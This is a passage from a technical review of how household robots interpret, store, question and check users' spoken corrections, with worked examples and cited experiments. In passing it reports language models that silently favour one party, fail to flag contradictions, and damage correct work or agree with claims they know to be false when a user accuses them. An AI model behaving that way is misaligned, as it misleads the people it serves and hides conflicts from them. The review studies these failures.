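These tests mostly reward applying a correction broadly, and GIFT encourages this by instructing its language model to name categories instead of particular objects. If the person cares only about one borrowed laptop, the model will probably still propose a rule for electronics. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that the generality of the inferred intent can vary unpredictably, and that GIFT doesn't abstain when its inference is uncertain. The matching is also all or nothing, so a cheap calculator that counts as a laptop gets a laptop's full protection.

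Language models can apply a correction too broadly or too narrowly. *RLVF* (2024) gave text models feedback such as "Don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss" and found that they also applied it where it didn't belong. Training on invented examples of where the feedback should and shouldn't apply reduced this by 30%. In one of CRAFT's smaller development studies, a small language model wrote rules from verdicts, and most of its rules were too narrow.

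Storing the circumstances along with the rule would help with both errors, and it also guards against faulty summaries. *In-Context Learning for Robots* (2026), a survey, recommends keeping a correction as a conditional lesson that includes what the robot observed, what someone changed and what happened next. In its example of a jammed connector, an adjustment that worked because of high resistance is the wrong remedy if the real cause is misalignment.

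### Choosing a question

The robot can ask a question instead of waiting for informative feedback. A good question is one whose answer the robot can't already guess. Information theory measures the information in an answer in bits. A truthful yes-or-no answer provides one bit if both answers were equally likely beforehand, and less on average if one was more likely.

After the person has accepted the glass on the old spot, the three readings have probabilities of 0.49, 0.03 and 0.49. Asking "Should I keep drinks away from the laptop wherever it is?" would give the robot almost exactly one bit of information on average, because it expects a yes with a probability of 0.49. Asking "Should I keep drinks away from the edge?" would give it only 0.17 bits, because the answer is almost certainly no.

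*APRICOT* (Wang, Chin and colleagues, 2024) chooses questions this way for a robot that puts groceries into a fridge. A language model proposes five preferences that would explain two demonstrations, along with yes-or-no questions that might distinguish them. APRICOT asks the most informative question, updates the probability of each preference and repeats.

It also has a rule for when to stop. For each plan, it calculates how much worse the plan is than the best alternative under each preference, and averages these shortfalls by probability:

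expected shortfall = sum of [probability of a preference × (best plan's score − this plan's score)]

APRICOT stops asking questions once it finds a plan with an expected shortfall of 0.07 or less, and uses that plan. In the glass example, a free space away from both the laptop and the edge fits all three interpretations, so its shortfall is zero and the robot can put the glass there without finding out what the person meant. The robot needs to ask only when the interpretations differ on the places it might actually use.

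In 100 simulated cases, APRICOT identified the right preference 58% of the time and asked an average of 2.15 questions. A language model that asked no questions was right 35% of the time. Another that ran the whole conversation by itself was right 39% of the time, and APRICOT asked 72% fewer questions than it did.

Another language model played the user, and its wrong answers caused about a fifth of APRICOT's failures. In about a quarter of the failures, the true preference wasn't among the five candidates. For the more complicated preferences, asking too many questions lowered accuracy, because each answer was another chance for an error. With the models of 2024, preparing the candidates and questions took almost ten minutes, far too long for someone who has just said "Not there", though choosing each question afterwards took only milliseconds.

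### Asking or guessing

Information alone doesn't justify a question, because answering takes time and attention. Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, work out the trade-off for a robot that has failed at a task and must decide whether to trust its own diagnosis. The right repair costs 1, a wrong one costs 10 more, and a question costs 3. The person's answer is right 80% of the time, unhelpful 15% of the time and wrong 5% of the time. If the robot's diagnosis is right with probability p, the expected costs are:

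cost of acting = 11 − 10p

cost of asking = 6 − 1.5p

Asking has a lower expected penalty than acting when p is below about 0.59. With the same penalty values, a robot whose best reading of "Not there" has a probability of 0.49 should ask, because the expected penalty is 6.1 for acting and 5.3 for asking. At 0.95, the expected penalty is 1.5 for acting and 4.6 for asking, so the robot should act.

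The threshold depends on the penalties for asking and for making a mistake. If the penalty for asking is only 1, the robot should ask whenever p is below 0.82, and if it is 6, only when p is below 0.24. If the penalty for asking stays at 3 but the penalty for a mistake rises from 10 to 100, the threshold rises to 0.91. In the tests where CRAFT could ask, it did so only when its best action had a probability of acceptance between 0.25 and 0.75, however serious a mistake would be, so at 0.8 it would set the glass down beside the laptop without asking.

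People seem to take the stakes into account. According to *Act or Clarify?* (2026), they ask for clarification when their best available action could turn out much worse than what they would do if they knew more. By contrast, the six open vision-language models (VLMs) that Pathak and Krishna tested asked about equally often when the penalty for asking rose fourfold. The models' stated confidence also did not predict whether they were right, which is a problem for any rule based on p. Pathak and Krishna recommend using the model's measured accuracy instead. Zhang and colleagues don't claim that the ladder's averaged probabilities match how often it is right.

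The person may also correct the robot after it acts, without being asked. REVOIR, which Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) present in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, accounts for this when deciding whether to ask a question. For each possible answer to a question and each possible correction to an action, it estimates how well it would do afterwards and subtracts the effort required of the user. It asks only if asking scores higher than acting.

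On simulated cooking tasks, where simulated users had hidden preferences such as "use non-dairy milk", REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences when it had examples of other users. A model trained specifically to ask questions satisfied 44%, and it asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. In a separate question-answering test, also with simulated users, REVOIR asked fewer questions when users could correct its answers, because acting first and accepting a correction often worked just as well as asking.

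Guessing how far a correction reaches makes more sense when a mistake is easy to undo. If the robot puts an empty glass in the wrong place, the person can say so and the robot can move it. Asking is more useful before the robot carries a full cup over a laptop, because a later correction can't undo the damage from a spill.

CRAFT's tests with questions support asking sparingly. The robot could ask up to three questions per site, with a half-point penalty for each. In new scenes, it asked 1.65 on average with the ladder and 2.79 with the similar-scene memory. It still took fewer wrong actions with the ladder, 11.1 per 100 jobs compared with 13.0. In repeated scenes, it took 5.2 compared with 7.1. But each answer gave the robot a verdict on every available action, far more than a person conveys by saying "yes, there's fine".

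Real questions also interrupt people. In a user study of teaching a household robot about personal belongings, *EgoAsk* (2026) found that people worried less about what the robot had missed when it asked questions than when they had to lead the teaching themselves. They rated interruption highest, at 3.20 on average, when the robot asked during the task, compared with 2.28 when it waited until the end. But waiting made people reconstruct more of what had happened. *Real-Time Service Robot Replanning via Simple Button Interaction for Improved Task Success* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which interrupting computer users in the middle of a task caused more errors and anxiety than interrupting them at natural breaks.

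To space out its questions, the robot in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) applies a high penalty to asking just after it has asked one, and lowers the penalty over time. For the glass of water, a good moment to ask might be the start of the next delivery, when the robot has not yet put the drink down and the person can still see the table it is asking about.

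## What happens when corrections change or contradict each other?

Corrections can conflict in four ways, even when the robot judges well how broadly each one applies. A speaker may misspeak and correct themselves a moment later, as in "not over the phone, sorry, the laptop". A speaker's preference may change over time. Two people may want different things. Finally, several rules may each be reasonable but together make the robot's task impossible.

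How a robot should respond depends on why the corrections conflict. It should discard a remark that the speaker has since corrected, and update a preference that has changed. When two people disagree, neither remark is a mistake. When the rules together block every path, someone has to decide which rule to relax.

### Taking back a remark

Thierauf and colleagues built their system for speakers who correct their own instructions. It treats a sentence as a correction only if the sentence contains one of eleven signals, including "actually", "sorry", "oops", "wait" and "I mean", and shares some structure with the speaker's previous sentence. The second condition is needed because the signals also appear in ordinary instructions, such as "Wait for me to give you the block".

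The software then works out which part of the first instruction to replace. If someone says "pick up the block from the beta table" and then "actually, use the alpha table", the software replaces "the beta table" with "the alpha table" because both are locations. The verb "use" is only a placeholder, so the rest of the instruction stays the same.

If the robot is only driving towards the wrong table when a person corrects it, it stops and makes a new plan. If the person is teaching it a sequence of steps, the software deletes the wrong step so that the robot doesn't learn to drive to the wrong table, cancel, and drive to the right one every time.

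If the robot has already acted on an earlier instruction, it may have to undo that action before following the new one. In one demonstration, a robot arm had put a soda on a plate for meal three when the operator asked for meal one instead, which has no soda. The software compared the plate with the new goal and had the arm remove the soda before starting on meal one. In another, the operator asked for fries instead of grapes before the arm had put the grapes on the plate, so there was nothing to undo.

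Thierauf and colleagues also asked 30 people how they would interpret such instructions in pictures. Their choices matched the system's in 997 of 1,080 cases (92%). Agreement was lowest, at 79%, for pairs like "Move down" and "Move up instead", where the listener must decide whether to return to the starting point first. At least seven of the 36 questions contained no correction, so agreement on corrections alone may be slightly lower.

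The method has gaps when the remark is a constraint. "Keep the cup away from the phone" mentions two objects, so if the speaker adds "sorry, the laptop", the type of word may not show which one to replace. Because the system compares a repair with what the speaker has just said, it would probably not connect "actually, the laptop's fine now" with a rule from last month. Thierauf and colleagues also acknowledge that a robot cannot undo everything it has done.

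### Preferences that change

To handle corrections that change over weeks or months, the robot needs a memory it can revise. CarryOn, the system by Wang and colleagues, keeps a text file for each user with short entries such as "diet: vegetarian". The planner can add an entry during a conversation, and after each task a language model reviews the conversation for lasting facts the planner missed.

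Both should store only what will still be true in future sessions, such as "Always cook 2 eggs from now on" but not "no salt this time." When a user mentioned that he takes his charger everywhere and had to leave by five that day, CarryOn stored only the charger habit. A one-off request overrides the profile for that turn without changing it.

"Not over the laptop" is harder to classify than these examples because it contains neither "always" nor "this time". CarryOn instructs the model to store only standing prohibitions, so the model could easily discard this one.

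Wang and colleagues tested the memory with a real arm that made sandwiches from toast, lettuce and ham. The user stated a preference in one conversation, the researchers restarted the program, and the user then said only "Make me a sandwich". The system chose the right subtask in 24 of 24 cases, the same result as when the request spelled out the recipe. After another conversation in which the user's diet changed, it chose correctly in 20 of 24.

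A subtask is one step, such as adding the ham. The example sandwiches in the paper take three or four steps, so 24 subtasks amount to only six to eight sandwiches. The four errors may have spoiled up to four of them. The test is too small to show that revising a preference is harder than remembering one.

A new remark replaces an old one only if it goes under the same heading. If CarryOn files "keep drinks away from the laptop" under prohibitions and "my coffee goes next to the laptop" under habits, both remain unless the model deletes the first. When Zhang and colleagues ran their adaptation of CarryOn, it wrote 80 user facts and explicitly deleted none, but their simulated user gave only yes-or-no verdicts and never said that a preference had changed.

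An alternative is to keep every statement and calculate what follows from all of them. Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2026), in *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms*, do this with SocialBot, a dialogue agent without a robot body. It stores each remark as a norm, which consists of a behaviour, the context in which the norm applies, and whether the behaviour is required, optional or forbidden. When a permission and a prohibition clash, three rules decide:

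- A later permission for all or part of what a prohibition covers creates an exception to it.
- A later prohibition that covers everything a permission allows cancels the permission.
- In any other overlap, the prohibition wins, whichever came first.

*A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts* (2024) describes a related method. In its example, a sister said "Do not help me cook" weeks ago and now says "Help me cook these vegetables". The new request makes an exception for the vegetables.

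In the same way, "You can put my water bottle next to the laptop" would exempt the bottle from an earlier ban on drinks near the laptop. But "Put drinks wherever you like" would not lift the ban, because it is broader than the prohibition. To lift it, the person would have to mention the laptop. This is cautious, but it could annoy someone who meant to cancel the rule.

SocialBot answered correctly in all 1,536 test dialogues. The researchers built these dialogues to cover every combination of conflicts they had defined, and the only action in them was revealing what a user likes or dislikes. A robot would also need background knowledge that SocialBot's method assumes is already available, such as that a thermos contains a drink.

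### Changes that nobody announces

Zhang and colleagues tested CRAFT, whose scope ladder combines remembered verdicts with inferred rules, on six series of jobs in each comparison. In three of the six, the hidden rule changed halfway through without warning, for example from "rightmost object" to "leftmost". Each of these three series had ten scored jobs before the change and ten after it. The figures for the jobs before the change can be calculated from the totals in the paper.

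| Method | Accepted before the change | Accepted after the change | Wrong actions started after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ladder, first comparison | 24 of 30 | 21 of 30 | 9 |
| Frontier agent | 22 of 30 | 23 of 30 | 4 |
| DROC adaptation | 22 of 30 | 19 of 30 | not reported |
| Ladder, second comparison | 23 of 30 | 17 of 30 | 9 |
| CarryOn adaptation | 19 of 30 | 22 of 30 | 5 |

The ladder did better than the CarryOn adaptation before the change and worse after it. Each comparison had three series, so these differences are only suggestive. An accepted job doesn't prove that the robot has learned the new rule, because the old and new rules sometimes allow the same object.

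The ladder doesn't give recent verdicts more weight, so old ones can outweigh a new correction. In a scene it has met before, it takes a vote among the three most similar past verdicts. Suppose a person has twice accepted a glass beside the laptop and now objects. If the three scenes are about equally similar, the vote is still two to one for putting the glass there, and a robot that can't ask any more questions will do so again.

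Zhang and colleagues tried deleting outdated approvals. Whenever someone rejected an action, the software removed earlier approvals of the same action in scenes with the same perceived facts. In repeated scenes, this raised the post-change score from 0.351 to 0.378, still far below the 0.883 of a robot given the true rule.

Confident rules are the other cause. With CRAFT's assumed error rate of 5%, each verdict shifts the odds between two competing rules by a factor of 0.95 / 0.05 = 19. Suppose the robot starts out undecided between "use the white plate" and "use the blue plate", and the person accepts the white plate five times and then rejects it three times:

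odds for white after five acceptances: 19⁵, or about 2.5 million to 1

odds for white after three rejections: 19², or 361 to 1

CRAFT moves 0.2% of the probability back towards the starting values before each job, which speeds up recovery. Even so, a simulated arm in an early demonstration failed to recover. After the rule changed from the white plate to the blue one, the arm put a bowl on the white plate three more times. Its confidence fell only to about 0.84, above the 0.75 level at which it would have asked a question. In three other jobs after the change, it failed to find the bowl and received no feedback.

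Confident rules may be a bigger problem than memory. In the first comparison, memory alone accounted for only one of the ladder's nine wrong actions after a change. The tests don't isolate the reason, but the frontier agent and the CarryOn adaptation may have coped better with changes because they can rewrite a note after one or two contradictions, whereas the DROC adaptation can only add new entries.

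An outdated prohibition is harder to discover than these tests suggest. The simulated robot had to push one of three or four objects in every job, so it soon received a "no" for following an outdated rule. The robot with the glass of water gets no such feedback when it keeps avoiding the laptop.

### Two people, one laptop

Wang and colleagues tested CarryOn with two users who lived in different places and had different habits. The robot had to choose items such as a cap, an umbrella or a charger for an activity like running or commuting. It chose the right subtask in 16 of 16 cases with one user's profile in memory, and in 16 of 18 with both. The paper doesn't say whether the two errors came from mixing up the users.

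The planner's prompt contains every user's profile, and only an instruction to apply the requester's profile keeps them separate. CarryOn treats whoever last gave their name as the speaker. If Anna introduces herself and Ben then speaks without giving his name, his remark may end up in her profile.

Separate profiles work for sandwiches, but Anna's rule "not over my laptop" should apply whoever orders the coffee, because it protects her property. Under CarryOn's instructions, the planner should ignore Anna's profile, including this rule, when Ben asks for a cup. SocialBot handles this better. When a user called Jan asks what another user, Karli, likes, the software checks Karli's norms because the information is Karli's. A robot could similarly check the rules of the laptop's owner. But if Anna and Ben share the laptop and disagree about it, SocialBot's method would not settle the disagreement,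 because it cannot weigh several people's norms against each other.

*Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings* (2022) describes a system that merges what several speakers say into one norm. In its example, a bus driver and several friends give their views on eating on the bus, and the system's confidence that eating is allowed changes with each view. Merging makes sense for a general custom, but if the rule is about one housemate's laptop, three others who don't care could outweigh the owner.

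If the software gives both wishes to a language model, its answer may follow one without mentioning the conflict. *Silent Arbitration* (Lee, Kum and colleagues, 2026) tested five small and mid-sized models on pairs of opposing roles with equal authority, such as representing both the buyer and the seller. The models identified the conflict in 72% of cases when asked directly, but mentioned it in only 22% while doing a task. In 45% of answers they followed one role and dropped the other, and they did not always favour the two roles equally. With the buyer and seller, the buyer's side prevailed in 48% of answers and the seller's in 14%. A household robot with a similar bias could favour one person's wishes for reasons unrelated to the household.

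### Rules that block every path

Rules can also conflict when nobody has changed their mind or disagreed. Suppose a robot has to carry a cup of coffee from a machine at the back of a table to a person at the front. The table is 120 centimetres wide, and a laptop, a phone and some ink drawings lie in a row across it. The robot has learned from three separate corrections to keep drinks at least 25 centimetres from each of them, and the cup has to stay above the table. Together, these rules can leave the robot with no path to the person.

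| Object | Position across the table | Stretch it blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Laptop | 20 cm | 0 to 45 cm |
| Phone | 60 cm | 35 to 85 cm |
| Drawings | 100 cm | 75 to 120 cm |

The three stretches overlap and cover the whole width, so the centre of the cup cannot cross the row anywhere. If the robot drops the phone rule, a 30-centimetre gap opens between 45 and 75. If it drops the laptop rule or the drawings rule instead, a 35-centimetre gap opens at one edge of the table.

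Any two of the rules are therefore compatible, so software that compares rules in pairs will find no conflict. SocialBot's method would also miss the problem, because it looks for clashes between permissions and prohibitions, and these are three prohibitions. It treats even "You must bring the coffee" as permission to bring it.

With summed costs, the robot delivers the coffee but breaks a rule, and the person may never find out. Suppose entering the laptop's zone adds 10 to the cost, the drawings' zone 6 and the phone's zone 4, and the routes are otherwise equally good. The planner then routes the robot through the phone's zone. If the penalty is the same everywhere in that zone, the shortest way through the gap passes directly over the phone in the middle.

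With hard limits, all three objects are safe, but the coffee doesn't arrive. A planner like Seffo and colleagues' STPR can at least report that no permitted path exists, but the person still has to work out why. This is harder if the software merges all forbidden areas into one region, as Santos and colleagues' does, unless it also records which remark each part came from.

If the corrections are stored as a list of text rules, the outcome depends on the language model that reads them. The three sentences don't contradict each other, so the model can detect the problem only if it also works out the distances. Otherwise it may command the arm to deliver the cup while avoiding all three objects, which is impossible for the controller to do.

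Language models often fail to point out contradictions, even those that are plain from the text. *ConInstruct* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gave models writing tasks with incompatible demands, such as an email of exactly five sentences that must contain at least ten. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, a model from 2025, was good at detecting such conflicts when asked to look for them. During the task itself, it alerted the user in only 45% of cases, which was the best result. GPT-4o, from 2024, wrote an answer without flagging the problem in 97.5% of cases with one or two conflicts. Newer models may do better, but a robot shouldn't depend on the planner to report contradictions unprompted.

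### Finding the conflict and explaining it

A robot can search for the conflict directly. *Graph-Based Heuristics for Minimum Constraint Removal in Cluttered Robot Motion Planning* (2026) addresses how to find the smallest set of obstacles whose removal would open a path. On the blocked table, removing any one of the three objects is enough. In that paper, "removal" means moving the object out of the way. The robot could also do this here by asking the person to move the phone instead of asking to break the rule about it.

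The search is difficult in general because breaking a rule a second time does not add to a route's total. In an example from the paper, the best route to a halfway point requires removing two obstacles, and continuing from there requires removing two more, for a total of four. Another route through the same point requires removing only three. The software therefore cannot build the best route by finding the best way to each point along it.

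*Revisiting the Minimum Constraint Removal Problem in Mobile Robotics* (Thomas, Mastrogiovanni and Baglietto, 2023) shows that the problem is NP-hard even in some restricted cases, so no known method solves every large case quickly. The problem is manageable, however, for n obstacles without holes on a flat surface if fewer than (n + 1) / 3 of them must be removed. The blocked table meets this condition, since only one of its three obstacles must be removed and 1 is less than 4/3. With three rules, the software can simply try all eight combinations.

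Other methods start from the robot's requirements, written in temporal logic, a formal language for conditions such as "always", "never" and "eventually". *Unsynthesizable Cores* (2014) describes software that takes requirements a robot cannot meet and finds a minimal subset that is still impossible to meet. For the table, this subset contains four requirements: eventually deliver the coffee, and never enter the zone of the laptop, the phone or the drawings. If any one were dropped, the robot could meet the other three. The subset would leave out a rule about staying out of the bedroom, so the person would see only the requirements that conflict. Because the subset includes the delivery, the person could also resolve the conflict by fetching the coffee themselves.

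*On the Minimal Revision Problem of Specification Automata* (2014) looks for the smallest change that would make the requirements achievable. It cites an earlier paper, *Sorry Dave, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, on explaining unachievable robot tasks to users in natural language.

Counting rules doesn't show which one should give way, because dropping any of the three would resolve the conflict. In *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* (2017), an example robot vacuum cleaner has a duty, a safety norm, a moral norm and a social norm, each with a weight that determines which gives way. *Policy-Adaptable Methods For Resolving Normative Conflicts Through Argumentation and Graph Colouring* (2025) aims to keep the most important and relevant set of compatible norms. Both approaches require information about how important each norm is, which a correction like "not over the laptop" doesn't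 include.

The robot can ask the person to relax a rule without dropping it entirely. At 45 centimetres across the table, the cup is still 25 centimetres from the laptop and 15 from the phone. The robot could say: "Your rules for the laptop, the phone and the drawings block every way to you. May I pass 15 centimetres from the phone, or could you move it?" If the person says yes, the robot can deliver the coffee without carrying the cup directly over anything. But that answer is also a new remark, and it's unclear how widely it applies. Unless the person says otherwise, the robot should apply it to this delivery only and keep the 25-centimetre rule in memory.

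## Can a user's correction make the robot less safe?

A person who lets the robot pass 15 centimetres from the phone knowingly accepts less protection for the phone. Corrections can also make a robot less safe unintentionally, in at least five ways. For three of these, experiments have produced the underlying mistake, though without a real hazard. The other two follow from how the systems work but are untested in the papers on those systems.

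### Five ways a correction can backfire

Suppose a robot keeps half a metre away from the gas stove. While it is clearing the table, it stops short of a plate, and someone says "you can go closer", meaning closer to the plate. If the robot applies this permission to every distance it keeps, it may later carry a paper bag too close to a lit burner.

A user's remark can already lift a stored restriction. In the sandwich experiment with CarryOn, the system by Wang and colleagues, a vegetarian user's change of diet led the system to include ham in its next plan. The user wanted this change. A misunderstood remark could remove a rule about an allergy in the same way, although this danger is inferred rather than observed.

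A correction can also state something false. For example, someone who has turned off one burner and forgotten the other might say "the stove is off", and the robot might then put a plastic bowl on the hot burner. Experiments in simulation have tested false statements, but only about where objects are. According to *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026), software agents built on language models damage work they have finished correctly when a later message falsely accuses them of a mistake. A household robot with this weakness might close a gas tap, be told that it left the tap open, and turn it again, which could reopen it. The paper also cites evidence that a language model can recognise a claim as false and still agree with it, so its test scores the agent's actions and the damage they leave.

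Sometimes the rule is right but the robot applies it to the wrong object. A person facing the robot says "don't put anything on the left burner", and the robot takes this to mean its own left. It then avoids the cold burner and puts a chopping board on the hot one. The person may also stop watching, because they think the robot will avoid the hot burner.

Robots sometimes misidentify the object a user means. In *Active Perception for Embodied Disambiguation*, Liu and Yang (2026) had a real robot arm choose between similar objects in nine scenes. In five of them, the requested object was in view, but the first camera image lacked the detail needed to identify it reliably. When the robot chose from that image without asking, it picked the wrong object in three of the five. The experiment tested selecting objects rather than avoiding them, but a robot must also identify the right object to follow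 a constraint about it. Feng and colleagues list grounding vague instructions as an open problem for safety rules given in language.

A good rule can also move the danger somewhere else. In another hypothetical case, a robot told "not over the laptop" takes the coffee around the far side, where a child is leaning on the table. No rule mentions the child, so the cup passes 10 centimetres from their head. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a survey, warns that a planner can satisfy a narrow constraint and still violate what the user meant by safety. Tabbara and colleagues want their filter to enforce only constraints that someone has stated, because a filter that guards against everything gets in the robot's way. Even a filter that did this perfectly would still let the cup pass that close to the child.

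A correction can lead the robot to drop a feature that guarded against a rare hazard. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* includes an example in which a robot carries a full cup, and its features are distance to a bowl, cup tilt and laptop avoidance. The person says "Ignore what I said about the bowl, just avoid the laptop". In the MASK step, a language model that interpreted "just" literally could drop the tilt feature along with the bowl feature. If the cup usually has a lid, nobody would notice the missing feature until the robot carried a cup without one.

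MASK's 3.8% error rate includes features it kept but should have removed, so harmful deletions may be rarer than that. But the trials took place in simple grid worlds where the researchers had decided in advance which features were irrelevant, and none of those features protected against something that happens once a year. The trials therefore show that MASK can remove the wrong features, but not whether doing so causes harm.

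### Checking a correction against the world

Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Yield*, study false statements directly. They point out that researchers working on spoken corrections mostly study whether a robot can use a correction, and rarely whether it should trust one. Their method, GAVA, treats a correction as a hypothesis until observation supports or contradicts it.

Their agents act in ALFWorld, a text-only simulated household. An agent reads descriptions of rooms and furniture, chooses from a list of permitted commands, and carries out tasks such as heating, cooling or cleaning an object and putting it somewhere. Early in the task, a simulated person tells the agent where to find the object it needs. For each of 162 starting points, the researchers wrote a true and a false version of this claim, both naming places the agent could reach. They phrased each version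 in a neutral, a doubtful and an authoritative tone, for a total of 972 corrections.

GAVA can accept the claim, reject it, inspect the place or ask the speaker. If its observations don't settle the matter, it gives the claim a probability p of being true and compares the expected losses:

loss from accepting = (1 − p) × cost of accepting a false claim

loss from rejecting = p × cost of rejecting a true claim

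In the first test, both penalties were 1 and p was 0.5, so either choice had an expected loss of 0.5. Asking had a penalty of 0.25 and inspecting had a penalty of 0.10, so GAVA inspected. In one task, the person claims that a saltshaker is in cabinet 2. The agent goes there, opens the closed cabinet, sees only a glass bottle and a plate, and rejects the claim.

Cheng and colleagues compared GAVA with four fixed policies. Half the claims were true, so the accuracy they report gives the rates of both errors:

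| Policy | False claims accepted | True claims rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Always accept | 100% | 0% |
| Accept if the place is reachable | 100% | 0% |
| Always reject | 0% | 100% |
| Always inspect | 0% | 0% |
| GAVA | 0% | 0% |

The perfect scores depend heavily on the setting, where an agent that opens a cabinet receives a complete and truthful list of its contents. No camera can provide that. The researchers say the result confirms how their evidence rules work and doesn't show that GAVA is better than always inspecting. The second policy's result is still a useful warning, because many planners also check whether they can carry out an instruction, and that check caught none of the false claims.

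The robot also has to treat an object's absence as evidence. A version of GAVA that couldn't do this made no wrong decisions, but it never rejected a false claim and left half of all corrections undecided.

In later tests, the agents carried out whole tasks, and the speaker sometimes gave unhelpful or wrong answers to their questions. Each action carried a penalty of 1 and each wrong decision a penalty of 6. When the speaker's reliability was known, GAVA made no wrong decisions in 340 cases, but it began by inspecting in 306 of them. A version designed for a perfectly reliable speaker was wrong in 7.6% of cases.

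When Cheng and colleagues gave GAVA counts of where each kind of object had been in earlier tasks, it needed fewer inspections. Compared with always inspecting, its average cost in actions and questions fell by 0.56 in one set of cases and 0.66 in another. But it made four wrong decisions out of 340 in the first set and four out of 308 in the second. Relying on the counts alone led to 32 wrong decisions in the second set. Cheng and colleagues don't report how many of these errors were false claims accepted and how many were true claims rejected. The test also doesn't show whether inspecting helps an agent that has the same counts and can ask questions.

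The study is a good model of how to test corrections, but it provides little evidence about physical safety. Every policy completed every task, because an agent sent to the wrong cabinet searched the next one. A false claim about a saltshaker adds only a few steps, but one about a stove can start a fire. Fixed rules also made the decisions, and they received each claim in a standard form, so the authoritative tone could not influence them. That tone might well influence a robot that uses a language model to interpret what people say.

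### Limits that no remark can loosen

A simple protection against harmful permissions is to let corrections only add limits. In Santos and colleagues' home robot, the keep-out region can only grow, so no remark can make the robot treat a wall as open floor.

However, this also makes mistakes last as long as the region does. If the vision-language model (VLM) marks most of a room as an "exercise station", the person can't undo it. Saying "you can drive over the rug now" might make things worse, because the software looks for the objects the person names and may mark the rug again. Suppose a household gives two corrections a week and one in twenty is mistaken. If the robot kept them all, it would gain about five false limits a year. An owner whose robot can no longer reach the kitchen might switch off all the limits.

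CRAFT, the framework by Zhang and colleagues, instead keeps a site's declared rules in a separate store, and only those rules are protected from feedback. A learning method may propose actions, but only a supervisor program can send them to the robot. Successful motions can't remove a prohibition either, so the rule still applies even if the robot carries ten cups over the laptop without a spill. Everything the robot learns outside the store can still be revised, so most mistakes remain fixable.

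This design is sensible, but Zhang and colleagues have so far built only part of the rule store. Their experiments measure how well the robot learns unstated requirements, not whether feedback could get around a declared rule. The design also has a drawback. If a declared rule is wrong, correcting the robot doesn't help, and someone with access to the store has to change the rule.

### A shield against contact

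CarryOn has a protective program, called the shield, that doesn't depend on what the robot has learned about its user. Before a vision-language-action model (VLA) moves the arm, the shield predicts where the gripper and the object it holds will be over the next five actions, or about a quarter of a second. If an action would bring either within 6.67 centimetres of an obstacle, the shield blocks that action and the ones after it. If it blocks the first action, the arm backs away and upwards. The shield treats everything the cameras see as an obstacle, except the object to grasp, the surface under it and the destination.

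Wang and colleagues tested the shield in 900 simulated runs with a VLA that its developers had trained on 19,664 safe demonstrations. The last column follows from the two rates in the paper:

| System | Violated a constraint | Finished safely | No violation, but not finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-trained VLA | 52.6% | 25.3% | 22.1% |
| With an earlier filter (VLSA) | 37.7% | 25.4% | 36.9% |
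| With CarryOn's shield | 6.1% | 25.6% | 68.3% |

The shield prevented nearly nine in ten violations, far more than safety training had. Without safety training, the same model violated constraints in 71.1% of runs. But the share of tasks that the robot finished safely hardly changed, so the shield mostly replaced unsafe runs with unfinished ones. The trade-off was better on a real arm with an obstacle in the way. The arm finished without contact in all 20 attempts with the shield and in none without it.

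The shield only checks for contact, regardless of what the objects are, so it would let a full cup pass 10 centimetres above the keyboard or 10 centimetres from the child's head. A misunderstood remark can also weaken the shield, because a VLM infers the destination from the instruction and the shield then permits contact with it. If the VLM interprets "put the cup by the laptop" as "on the laptop", the shield no longer treats the laptop as an obstacle.

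The robot needs to protect the child at the table even if nobody mentions them. CORE, the system in *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (2026), infers safety constraints from what the robot sees and enforces them while it moves. *A Generalizable Approach to Safety-Aware Robotic Behavior Planning* (2026) describes a robot that keeps a written list of safety rules, selects the relevant ones before it plans, and adds new ones when it meets a situation that the list doesn't cover. Either approach could in principle produce the rule "keep hot drinks away from people", but it could also produce rules that the household doesn't want and that somebody would have to correct.

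### Confirming a rule, and who may change it

Before storing a rule, the robot can repeat it in its own words: "I'll keep drinks away from this laptop from now on. Is that right?" The person can then catch a misheard word, a wrong object or a rule that is too broad. This works only if the question makes clear what the robot has understood, and Liu and Yang's experiments suggest that looking more closely before asking helps. In two of their scenes, the user wanted one of several medicines. A robot that moved its camera could read the labels and ask about the medicines by name, while versions that did not move the camera asked about the packages' appearance. One of these asked about appearance again after the user had named the medicine.

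Asking questions also can't reveal what neither the user nor the robot has noticed. The robot that could move its camera found the right object in all nine scenes, while the versions that only asked questions failed in the two scenes where the object was outside the first view. Similarly, someone who wrongly believes the stove is off will confirm it when the robot asks. To catch the mistake, the robot has to check the burner, as GAVA checks the cabinet.

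Confirming rules takes time, and people who have to approve every rule may start saying yes without listening. It would make sense for the robot to ask for confirmation only when a change removes protection, and to store a new prohibition at once, letting the person withdraw it later.

The robot can also limit who may change each rule. For example, anyone in the room could stop it or add a limit, but only the laptop's owner could lift the laptop rule, and only an adult chosen during set-up could change rules about the stove. None of the systems here enforces such a scheme. CRAFT assigns each kind of authority to exactly one software component, but Zhang and colleagues have not evaluated an interface for human operators. Since CarryOn takes people's word for who they are, a child who says "I'm Anna" could change Anna's rules.

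Strict limits on who can change the robot's rules can also cause harm. A visiting nurse might be unable to lift a rule that keeps the robot out of the bedroom when the patient needs the medicine it is carrying.

### Caution, permission and "stop"

Checking corrections can also be dangerous, because people often correct a robot when they have information it lacks. If someone says "there's a baby behind you" and the robot's only camera faces forwards, the robot may reject the warning and keep reversing. Cheng and colleagues cite research on answering questions about images that found a trade-off between accepting false claims and rejecting true ones. Their "always reject" policy is the extreme case, since it rejects every claim, true or false.

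GAVA avoids part of this problem by treating a warning it lacks evidence for as unknown, not contradicted. If a user warns of a baby and the robot doesn't see one, the baby may still be there. But if the robot keeps moving before the question is settled, the effect is the same as rejecting the warning.

The loss formulas point to a better answer, which is to treat warnings and permissions differently. In its main runs, GAVA gave both kinds of mistake the same cost. For a stove, the costs are very unequal. Suppose that putting a plastic bowl on a hot burner costs 100 and needlessly avoiding a cold one costs 1. If the robot can neither look nor ask, it should accept a claim when

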